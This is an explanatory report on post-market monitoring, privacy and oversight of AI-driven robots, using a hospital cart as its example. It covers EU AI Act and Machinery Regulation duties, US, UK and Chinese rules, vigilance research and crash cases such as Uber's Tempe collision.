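In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

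The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent video and other data about the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. An expert working for them recovered traces of it from the car's computer and showed that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla then found the data on its servers. Its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that the company meant to hide it.

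The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. The award against Tesla was about $243 million, made up of its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much the trouble over the data influenced them.

Driver assistance is a borderline case of a robot. The car senses its surroundings and uses learned software to steer and brake, but a driver has to supervise it constantly. The problem of access exists with or without that supervision. It could be worse with a hospital cart, because the patient doesn't own the cart and can't hire someone to search its memory.

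Two inexpensive design choices would make such a dispute less likely. After a collision, the cart could keep its own copy until the hospital releases it. It could also send the hospital a hash of the uploaded file, a short code computed from the contents. If the manufacturer later produced a file with a different hash, everyone would know it wasn't the original. Neither measure requires the hospital to interpret the data.

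### Privacy on wards and in homes

A cart that films for 18 hours a day mostly records people who will never have an accident with it. Many of them are ill, and a picture of someone outside a cancer ward can reveal a diagnosis. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives health data special protection. It also requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

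These rules limit logging but don't prohibit it. They are a good reason to keep numerical data for a long time and images only briefly, and to blur faces before pictures leave the hospital. But blurring can hide whether a patient was looking at the cart, and a model may respond differently to the altered image. For accidents, the hospital could keep the encrypted original and send out only the blurred copy.

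Privacy law can also help an injured patient get access to the record. She can ask the hospital for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which may include video of the accident, although the hospital may have to obscure other people in it.

Cameras in homes are more intrusive, and strangers can end up seeing what they record. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum had been posted in private groups on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The robots had sent the images to their maker, iRobot, and some of the workers a contractor employed to label them for training had posted them. iRobot replied that the devices were development models and that the people using them had agreed to share data, though they probably hadn't agreed to share it with strangers online. For monitoring, a home robot could often store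 distances from a depth sensor instead of images, but without images it is harder to tell why a vision model failed.

### Surveillance of staff

The log of a hospital cart also records the people who work around it. It may show when each nurse answered a call for help and how long she took to unload a drawer. A manager could use these entries to rank nurses, even though nobody collected them for that purpose. In Germany, employers need the agreement of the works council, which represents the staff, before introducing technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

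This is a safety problem as well as a question of fairness, because nurses who expect a manager to use the log against them have a reason not to press the button that saves it. Aviation faced the same problem with recordings of pilots' conversations, and EU law on air accidents generally reserves those recordings for safety investigations. A hospital could similarly give its safety team the full log and managers only the totals for each ward. The protection can't be absolute, since a court may need the log if someone deliberately pushed a cart into a patient.

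### Securing the connection

Attackers can also get into a robot through the connection it uses to send reports. *When AI Moves*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2025 in several walking and humanoid robots made by Unitree. An attacker might be able to take full control of a robot and use it to reach other robots nearby. VicOne sells monitoring for robots, so it has an interest in stressing such dangers, but the flaw is well documented. An attacker with this control may also be able to alter or erase the robot's log, which is a good reason to store a copy elsewhere.

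The paper behind VicOne's account, *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), also examined the data that Unitree's G1 humanoid automatically sends to remote servers. The G1 sent sensor and status data every five minutes without notifying its operator or asking for consent. The researchers considered this a breach of EU privacy law.

Such telemetry is technically similar to the nightly report that the hospital cart sends to its manufacturer, but the hospital has agreed to that report and knows what is in it. The contract should list each type of data, its destination and the people who may read it. Encryption protects the report in transit but can also prevent the hospital from checking its contents. The hospital's network staff can still measure how much data each cart sends and where it goes. The nightly report is only a few kilobytes, so a cart that sends a gigabyte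 every night is sending other data too.

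## What must designers and manufacturers do once a robot is in use?

The manufacturer writes a post-market monitoring plan before the first sale and revises it while the robots are in use. The plan states who reads the nightly report from every cart, which numbers matter and what to do when one of them rises, because the reports are of little use without those decisions.

### A monitoring plan for the hospital cart

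A plan names the data sources, the indicators to calculate from them, a threshold for each, the review dates, and the corrective action to take when an indicator crosses its threshold. For the cart, the sources would include the nightly reports, complaints from the wards, repair records and the remote supervisor's notes.

AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends in a non-binding guide that firms base their monitoring indicators on the risk assessment. If the assessment lists collisions with patients, the monitoring plan should include a count of them. It also recommends combining automatic alerts with regular manual tests, because a slow decline may not set off an alert. In the guide's example, three successive tests show accuracy falling from 99.8% to 99.6% and then to 99.2%, all above the required minimum of 98%.

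AESIA also advises caution when results improve even though nobody has changed the system. A drop in near-miss reports from the wards, for instance, may only mean that nurses have stopped filing them.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, calls for the manufacturer to write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument consists of claims, such as that the cart leaves itself enough room to brake. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests one of these claims while the product is in use. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the manufacturer has to correct either the robot or the argument. Average delivery time is not a safety performance indicator, because a cart that delivers on time can still be dangerous.

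UL 4600 is best known for its use with self-driving vehicles, but the method suits the cart too. Here are three indicators with invented values, for a fleet at 200 hospitals that each run their carts for 1,000 hours a month:

| Claim | Indicator and source | Threshold | Review | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carts touch a person at most once in 100,000 hours | Contacts across the fleet, from bumpers and ward reports | 6 or more in a month | Monthly, and after every update | Halve the speed, or return to the previous software, until engineers find the cause |
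| At most one trip in 1,000 leaves too little room to brake | Trips on which the laser scanner measures an obstacle in the cart's path within braking distance, counted per hospital | 13 or more in a month at one hospital | Weekly | Call the hospital and keep carts out of the area concerned |
| The runtime monitor detects at least 90% of failures | Reported contacts and near misses for which it raised no alarm | 4 or more of the last 10 | After every report | Make the monitor more sensitive, then retrain it |

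The fleet runs 200,000 hours a month, so the claim about contacts allows two contacts with people a month. Six or more trigger an alert, which would happen by chance in about 1.7% of months, or once every five years. If the true rate tripled, the chance of an alert in the first month would be 55%. The weakness of this indicator is that it can detect a problem only after carts have hit people.

Tracking braking room gives an earlier warning than counting contacts. If a trip takes ten minutes, each hospital has 6,000 trips a month, and the claim allows for six with too little braking room. A normal hospital would reach 13 in about 0.9% of months, so if the manufacturer phoned every hospital that reached 13, it would make almost two unnecessary calls a month across all 200. If new mirrored doors tripled the rate at one hospital, its count would reach 13 in the first month about 91% of the time.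 Contacts are too rare to show such a change this quickly, because a single hospital would average only one in 100 months. The count uses the laser scanner because a learned model can't count an obstacle it has failed to detect, although scanners have blind spots too, including glass.

The last indicator tests the monitor itself. A monitor that detects 90% of failures has only about a 1.3% chance of missing four or more out of ten. Making the monitor more sensitive is a temporary fix, because it also produces more false alarms.

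The plan should name a person with the authority to slow down or stop the whole fleet, and set a deadline for using it. Otherwise an engineer who wants to stop 500 carts may first have to argue with the sales department. The manufacturer also has to keep the previous version of the software so that it can restore it. After a correction, the manufacturer continues to count bad trips. If a hospital's bad trips fall from 18 a month to six, the manufacturer can be fairly confident within a month or two that the correction worked.

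### Articles 72 and 20 of the AI Act

The AI Act makes much of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Its current monitoring rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the AI system's lifetime, so a provider that only waits for complaints breaks the rule. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The cart, for example, could interact with a lift whose software learns the building's traffic.

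The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect. The article mentions data that deployers "may" provide but does not itself oblige a hospital to provide any, so the manufacturer still needs a contract with the hospital to get the data.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers to act on the findings. A provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If it becomes aware that the system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

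Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall brings back machines that customers already have. Disabling is the fastest of the four but can also be the most disruptive. If a manufacturer switched off every cart overnight, 200 hospitals would have to find porters by morning.

Article 72 requires a provider to look for problems, and the data it collects may give it the "reason to consider" that triggers Article 20. A provider that ignored this data could hardly claim that it had no such reason.

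### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

Neither article applies directly to machinery any more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but reach products under those in Section B only through each sector's own legislation.

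The Commission must now add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (monitoring) and 73 (serious incidents). They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council of member states each have two months to object and can extend that period by two more, so the Commission has to adopt the acts well before that date.

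Article 20 is not on the list. The European Union's Machinery Regulation has a similar rule. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must also inform the authorities if the machine presents a risk. The rule does not mention disabling the machine, investigating the causes or informing the business that uses it. In practice a manufacturer can hardly correct a cart without contacting the hospital, but it might not make contact until weeks after learning of the danger.

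A larger difficulty is that manufacturers have a duty to correct a machine only if it doesn't comply with the law. The Machinery Regulation's safety requirements apply to hazards that exist under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a cart that collides with people near mirrored doors complied with the law, because nobody foresaw the problem. Each reported collision weakens that argument, at least for carts sold afterwards, and national authorities can also act against a compliant machine that endangers people. But the manufacturer's duty to correct may still not cover the unforeseen risks that monitoring is meant to find.

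Many robots may never come under the new requirements. A UK government memorandum, included in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, sets out two conditions for high-risk machinery. The AI must be a safety component, and the machine must belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides for outside assessment. A machine can meet the second condition even if its manufacturer is allowed to assess it themselves because they followed official standards. The UK government believes, based on talks with industry, that relatively few machines currently meet both.

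The hospital cart shows how uncertain this is. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. According to a recital, a system meant only for automation or convenience has no safety function, so the manufacturer may argue that its steering model only automates driving. But the model's failure can injure a patient, which seems to satisfy the second part of the definition. The cart would still have to fall into a listed category. The most likely category covers machines with self-evolving safety systems, and it is unclear whether that includes a model with fixed parameters.

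If the cart falls outside, its manufacturer has only the general duties in the Machinery Regulation. It must test samples of machines already on the market "when deemed appropriate" given the risks, and keep a register of complaints, faulty machines and recalls "if necessary". These duties are much weaker than a duty to monitor actively and systematically, and the manufacturer will usually decide what is appropriate.

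The amendment also dropped the binding template for monitoring plans that the original AI Act required the Commission to adopt by 2 February 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union justifies the change by saying that it lets providers fit their monitoring systems to their own organisations. That is reasonable, since a cart and a recruitment program need different indicators, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans that have no common structure. A small firm that has never written such a plan can still use the voluntary template.

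### Which duty applies to which robot

The dates differ by type of robot. "High-risk" in the table has the AI Act's meaning.

| Robot | December 2026 | From 20 January 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot or hospital cart | Machinery Directive: no explicit duty to monitor after sale | Machinery Regulation: sample tests and a complaints register where the risks call for them; correction and recall | The same, plus rules reflecting Article 72 if the AI is high-risk |
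| Household robot, such as a vacuum cleaner | Radio or electrical equipment law: sample tests and a complaints register where appropriate | No change | Article 72 as well, in the probably rare case that the AI is high-risk |
| Medical robot | Medical Device Regulation: monitoring system, plan and regular reports | No change | Article 72 as well if the AI is high-risk, in one combined plan |
| Toy robot | Toy Safety Directive: sample tests and a complaints register where appropriate | No change | Article 72 as well if the AI is high-risk |
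| Drone | EU drone rules: sample tests and a complaints register for most models on general sale | No change | No direct Article 72 duty |
| Road vehicle | Vehicle approval law: correction and recall; monitoring in service for fully automated driving systems | No change | No direct Article 72 duty |

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by electrical or radio equipment law, so robot vacuum cleaners have their own row in the table. Robot lawnmowers usually count as machinery.

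Drones and road vehicles were in Section B from the start. When the Commission writes new rules for them, it must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account, but that obligation does not extend to the monitoring duty in Article 72. Machinery will therefore have a firmer link to the monitoring duty than drones or road vehicles, although it is in the same section.

A robot that comes directly under the AI Act may also be exempt for a while. The Act will not cover high-risk products that were on the market before 2 August 2028 unless their design changes significantly. According to a recital, the exemption extends to new units of the same type and model. A manufacturer could launch a surgical robot in July 2028 and keep selling it unchanged for years without an Article 72 plan, although medical device law would still require monitoring. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason not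 to improve a learned model if the improvement might count as a significant change.

Medical device law may change as well. The Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 would relax the classification of some devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's annex. Machinery has already moved there, but Regulation 2026/1744 left medical devices in Section A. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, a German testing association whose members earn money from independent checks, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would create safety gaps by reducing those checks.

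The reform is not yet law, so the dates in the table still apply. If the move goes through, it would affect the monitoring of medical robots less than that of machinery, because medical device law already requires a monitoring plan. A robot that drops into a lower risk class could lose more monitoring, since makers of low-risk devices have lighter reporting duties.

### Recalls and updates

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products. Its full duties for manufacturers, including investigating complaints, apply only to products not covered by a specific EU product law, and most robots are covered by one. Its recall rules apply more widely, including to household and toy robots. In a recall, the manufacturer must directly notify every affected customer it can identify, which is easy if the robot works through an app. The recall notice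 may not play down the danger by using words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by saying that no accidents have been reported. Customers must normally be offered at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or refund.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, covers software faults that attackers could exploit. Manufacturers of connected products must fix these faults throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter life. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that change what the product does. With separate updates, the hospital can install a security update on its cart at once without also accepting a new steering model. The act does not cover medical devices or most road vehicles, which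 have their own security rules.

None of this obliges a manufacturer to keep improving a model that fails to detect feet, because that failure is a safety fault, not a security vulnerability. Any duty to correct it would have to come from the Machinery Regulation or the contract.

Updates can also cause harm. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the responsibilities of a manufacturer. The term covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planned update that makes the cart slightly worse at detecting people would not qualify. The manufacturer must still ensure that carts produced after a design change comply, but for carts already on the wards, a review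 after every update may be the only check.

### The two-year gap and the case against duplicate rules

Trade unions opposed the change for machinery. In Social Europe, representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake himself. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The representatives argue that machinery will now have no equivalent AI rules for up to two years, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry over the old ones.

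The industry's complaint was that two laws would regulate the same safety function. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment under the AI Act for a safety component and another under the Machinery Regulation for the complete machine. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' associations wanted more than this and asked the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's own AI provisions until at least 24 months after the official guidance was complete. The unions objected in November 2025, and by March 2026 the associations had dropped that request without giving a reason. They still wanted a delay to the cybersecurity rules and estimated the cost of compliance at more than €1 million per machine platform.

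The argument about duplication is weaker than it looks, because the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine the documents, risk management and quality systems it requires with those required by product law. The amending regulation itself lists these provisions in a recital. Still, a single text is easier to follow, especially for a firm without a legal department.

The unions' claim of a two-year gap also needs some qualification. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules for products would have applied from August 2027, so they would not have covered machinery in 2026 anyway. The amendment postponed those rules to August 2028 for all products, including medical robots, which stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, the move to Section B will add no further delay. Meanwhile, the Machinery Regulation will require outside assessment and a decision record for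 self-evolving safety systems from January 2027.

The unions have a stronger case about what happens if the Commission is late or leaves something out. Article 72 will apply to high-risk medical robots on 2 August 2028 without further action, but machinery will be subject to such a duty only if the Commission adopts a delegated act that imposes it.

Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But the Commission has yet to write most of those requirements, so the presumption covers little for now. It will be more useful after August 2028 if the machinery standards are late. The unions are right that standards can't create a protection missing from the law, but a careful manufacturer can use the AI Act's standards now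 as a guide to what it will probably have to do in 2028.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States has no general monitoring law for AI-based robots, so a manufacturer's duties depend on which regulator is responsible. The vehicle regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall when a car has a safety defect, and the manufacturer must notify owners and correct the defect free of charge. If the defect is in software, the manufacturer can correct it remotely. When the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after some had hit gates and chains, it had already corrected the fault through a software update.

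The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical robots. It requires manufacturers to have a system for handling complaints and can order extra surveillance for some devices. It can also approve a plan for changing a learned model. The manufacturer describes what it intends to change and how it will test each new version. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer may update the model within those limits without a new application. European machinery law has no close equivalent, though such a plan would suit a cart whose steering model changes several times a year.

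The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires firms to report dangerous defects. Its rules treat a firm as knowing what it would have known if it had checked the complaints it received with due care. A firm therefore gains much less by leaving complaints unread, but the rules do not force it to collect data that nobody has sent.

Probably none of the three regulators covers the hospital cart, because it is not a road vehicle, a medical device or a consumer product. The federal workplace safety agency could get involved, but it would regulate the hospital as an employer, not the cart's manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to monitor the cart mainly because of contracts and the threat of lawsuits.

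In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. The Act also requires the government to monitor the general performance of these vehicles and publish its findings. Doing its own monitoring makes the government less dependent on what manufacturers choose to report. Much of the scheme still needs detailed regulations, and it covers only road vehicles.

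For other robots, the UK government intends to align Great Britain's machinery rules with the EU's Machinery Regulation and is considering what to do about AI, according to the Department for the Economy's memorandum. Northern Ireland will apply the EU regulation from 20 January 2027, including the later additions on AI. From August 2028, the manufacturer of a high-risk robot might therefore need a monitoring plan to sell it in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

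China has approached humanoid robots mainly through technical standards. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry issued a framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with a part on safety and ethics. The framework sets out which standards experts should write, but does not itself require manufacturers to monitor anything. The binding duty comes from China's Civil Code, which covers products in general and requires a producer or seller to act only once it discovers a defect in a product already on sale. The producer or seller must then promptly warn customers, stop selling the product or recall it, and is liable for additional harm if it does not.

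## What must operators do, and how much can human supervisors catch?

A manufacturer's monitoring plan depends heavily on the organisation that runs the robot. The hospital has to notice, record and report near misses, and it may have to take a cart off the ward before the manufacturer replies.

### Seven tasks for an operator

Operators can reasonably be expected to follow the instructions, inspect the robot, train staff, watch its performance, record near misses, tell the manufacturer about problems and take the robot out of use when it becomes dangerous. For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives most of these tasks to deployers. Its rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to follow a system's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a porter who knows how to stop a cart but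 needs a manager's permission to do so lacks the necessary authority.

Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the manual largely determines how good the monitoring is. If the manual requires weekly bumper tests but doesn't cover reflections, a hospital that tests only the bumper has probably met its duty.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, if a deployer such as a hospital has reason to think a system may present a risk even when used correctly, it must suspend use of the system and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. The hospital doesn't have to prove a fault, which is sensible because it can't inspect the model. Article 26 doesn't mention near misses, although a record of them may be the hospital's only reason to suspect a risk.

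Workplace law imposes many of the same duties without mentioning AI. The EU's work equipment directive (2009/104/EC) requires employers to choose machines that suit the workplace and to keep them safe through maintenance. If a machine's safety depends on its installation, a competent person must inspect it before first use. Employers must also have a machine inspected after an accident, a modification or a long idle period that could have made it dangerous. The directive doesn't state whether a software update is a modification. A new steering model can change a cart's behaviour more than a new wheel does, so a cautious hospital would inspect the cart after either change.

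Employers must also train their staff and inform them about foreseeable abnormal situations and lessons from experience with the equipment. They must warn workers near a machine about its dangers, even if those workers don't use it. If carts have behaved oddly at the mirrored doors, the hospital should tell the nurses who walk past them. This is the closest the directive comes to a duty to learn from near misses.

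| Task | AI Act, Article 26 | EU workplace law |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Yes | Indirectly, through the duty to make work with the machine safe |
| Inspect the robot | Only if the instructions require it | Yes, after installation and after events that may have made it dangerous |
| Train staff | Yes, for the people who oversee the system | Yes, for everyone who uses the machine |
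| Watch performance | Yes, following the instructions | Indirectly, through the duties to maintain the machine and reassess risks |
| Record near misses | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Tell the manufacturer | Yes | No |
| Take the robot out of use | Yes, if correct use may present a risk | Indirectly, if workers can't use it safely |

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The agency that enforces it has no standard specifically for robots. A fault that nobody knows about is not a recognized hazard, but a hospital that had received three near-miss reports would find it hard to deny knowing about the fault. This could discourage hospitals from collecting reports, but not collecting them would protect a hospital only partly, because a hazard also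 counts as recognized if the employer's industry knows about it.

ISO 10218-2:2025, a voluntary international standard on robot applications and robot cells, is the most detailed guide for industrial robots. It mainly addresses the integrator, who has to give the operator information on safe use, maintenance and the remaining risks. A factory can turn this information into an inspection schedule and a training course. The standard does not cover service robots in places open to the public, so the hospital could only borrow ideas from it.

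### The missing article

The hospital will probably never have to comply with Article 26 for its delivery cart. Under the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, only a few of the AI Act's articles still apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine, and Article 26 is not one of them. The list of requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law includes the AI Act's design rules on human oversight, but not Article 26. From August 2028, the manufacturer of a high-risk cart will therefore have to design it so that people can oversee it, but no AI rule will require the hospital to assign anyone to do so.

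The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. But its delegated acts can amend only the annex of the Machinery Regulation that contains health and safety requirements, and these concern the design and construction of machines. The Commission could require a manual that explains how to supervise the cart and report faults, but it could hardly use the annex to impose the missing duties on the hospital. EUROGIP says the legislators aimed to reorganise obligations, not eliminate them, and that the effect will depend on the delegated acts. For deployers of machinery, however, the obligations seem to have been eliminated, at least within AI law.

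The work equipment directive still applies, but it protects workers. Measures for nurses will often, but not always, protect the patients in the same corridor. Nurses may learn to step aside when a cart approaches the mirrored doors, and the hospital may consider the risk to its staff small as a result, but a patient on crutches can't step aside as quickly. The directive also doesn't oblige the hospital to inform the manufacturer or keep the cart's logs.

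National governments could close much of the gap. The Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people while machines are being installed or used, as long as those rules don't allow modifications that conflict with the regulation. Great Britain, which is outside the EU, already requires employers to protect people who aren't their employees from risks created by the employer's work, as far as is reasonably practicable. Where national law has no such rule, the hospital's duties to patients come mainly from negligence law, and its duties to the manufacturer come mainly from their contract.

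The change also has some odd results. Medical devices stayed under the AI Act's direct rules, so from August 2028 a hospital will have to suspend a high-risk surgical robot that it suspects of being dangerous, but Article 26 won't require it to suspend a cart for the same reason. The Act's duty to support staff in developing AI literacy is also missing from the short list for high-risk machinery. The Act's literal wording therefore requires a hospital to support such training only if its cart is not high-risk, which legislators can hardly have intended.

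Article 26's deployer duties could still apply to a hospital if it used software to evaluate nurses from the carts' data. That software could be high-risk under the Act's separate rules on employment, in which case the duties would apply from December 2027.

### Private households

Someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner for their home has almost none of these duties. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, excludes personal, non-professional use. Workplace law applies to employers, and the EU's framework directive on safety at work doesn't even count domestic servants as workers.

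Owners can still be negligent, for instance if they let a robot that has already fallen down the stairs twice clean the landing above a playing child. But few will keep a list of near misses, so manufacturers of household robots have to rely more on automatic checks. They could also add a button to the app for reporting problems. A care service that places a robot in a client's home, however, counts as a deployer because it uses the robot professionally.

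### The supervisory function

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires robots that move around by themselves to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance. Through this function, the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders must work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are operational.

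The regulation defines this as "non permanent" surveillance. A technician doesn't have to watch every cart all day, because the cart must perform its safety functions itself and alert the technician to any unforeseen or dangerous situation that requires intervention. An ergonomic rule in the same regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress by, among other things, "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A design that needs someone to watch 20 camera feeds for a whole shift would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

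A cart can send an alert only about a situation it detects. If the runtime monitor misses an error, the technician has no reason to open that cart's camera picture and is unlikely to notice the error in time.

If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. A cart that loses its connection in a basement would have to stop there, so the hospital should extend the network or keep the carts upstairs. It is less clear whether the function counts as active when the connection works but nobody is at the desk. The words "non permanent" suggest that the technician may leave for a few minutes. But a hospital that left the desk empty all night would have nobody to respond to the alerts the regulation requires.

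US companies that run driverless vehicles differ in what they let their remote staff do. The trucking company Aurora told a US senator that its staff can provide only information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla told the same senator that its staff may, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. Under the Machinery Regulation, driving a cart remotely would go beyond the supervisory function and come under the rules for remote-controlled machines. Such a machine must stop automatically if, for example, the driver loses control or it receives no validation signal within a set time.

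### How well people keep watch

The ergonomic rule has good experimental support. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. When he gave people a half-hour break after each half-hour of watching, their performance held up much better.

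Robot failures are far rarer than Mackworth's jumps, and rarity makes detection harder. In a 2005 study in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If ten of a fleet's 10,000 daily tasks fail, the failure rate is 0.1%. The results may not hold at a rate that low, but they give no reason to expect a supervisor to do better.

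Reliable automation can make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system checked the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When checking the gauges was their only task, they caught most of the faults even with constant reliability. A hospital technician who also answers the telephone is therefore likely to be poor at catching the mistakes of a cart that has worked well for months.

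People may also follow automation when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some student volunteers a computerised aid for a simulated flight. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose aid did not flag those events, although the gauges showed everything they needed. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students took it about 65% of the time. Trained staff might do better, but some of the same researchers had found similar errors among professional pilots.

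The psychologist Peter Hancock has objected that experiments of this kind partly create the decline they measure, by making people do a dull task that they did not choose and cannot change. This fairly challenges the idea that attention always runs out after half an hour. But the advice for a robot's designer stays much the same, because watching carts that almost never fail is that kind of task.

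Companies handle fatigue differently. Interiano reports that Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, can take time off for fatigue and may report tiredness without fear of punishment. May Mobility's letter to the senator describes shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Mackworth's volunteers lost attention well within 75 minutes, but the comparison is loose because these staff respond to requests instead of watching a dial.

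### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

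The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency action, to avoid sudden braking after false alarms. An alert sounded and the car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez took the wheel almost at the moment the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards.

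No human can respond usefully to an alert in 0.2 seconds. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

They also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking installed by the carmaker, Volvo, whenever Uber's own software was driving. The company was therefore relying on one person to stay vigilant, which the vigilance experiments suggest people do badly.

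### How many robots one person can supervise

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent is on duty. Nobody could watch that many trips. Instead, the agents answer requests for information from the cars, then return to a pool to wait for the next one.

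According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The post treats Waymo's ratio of remote agents to cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. They probably do, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often they need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, and that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

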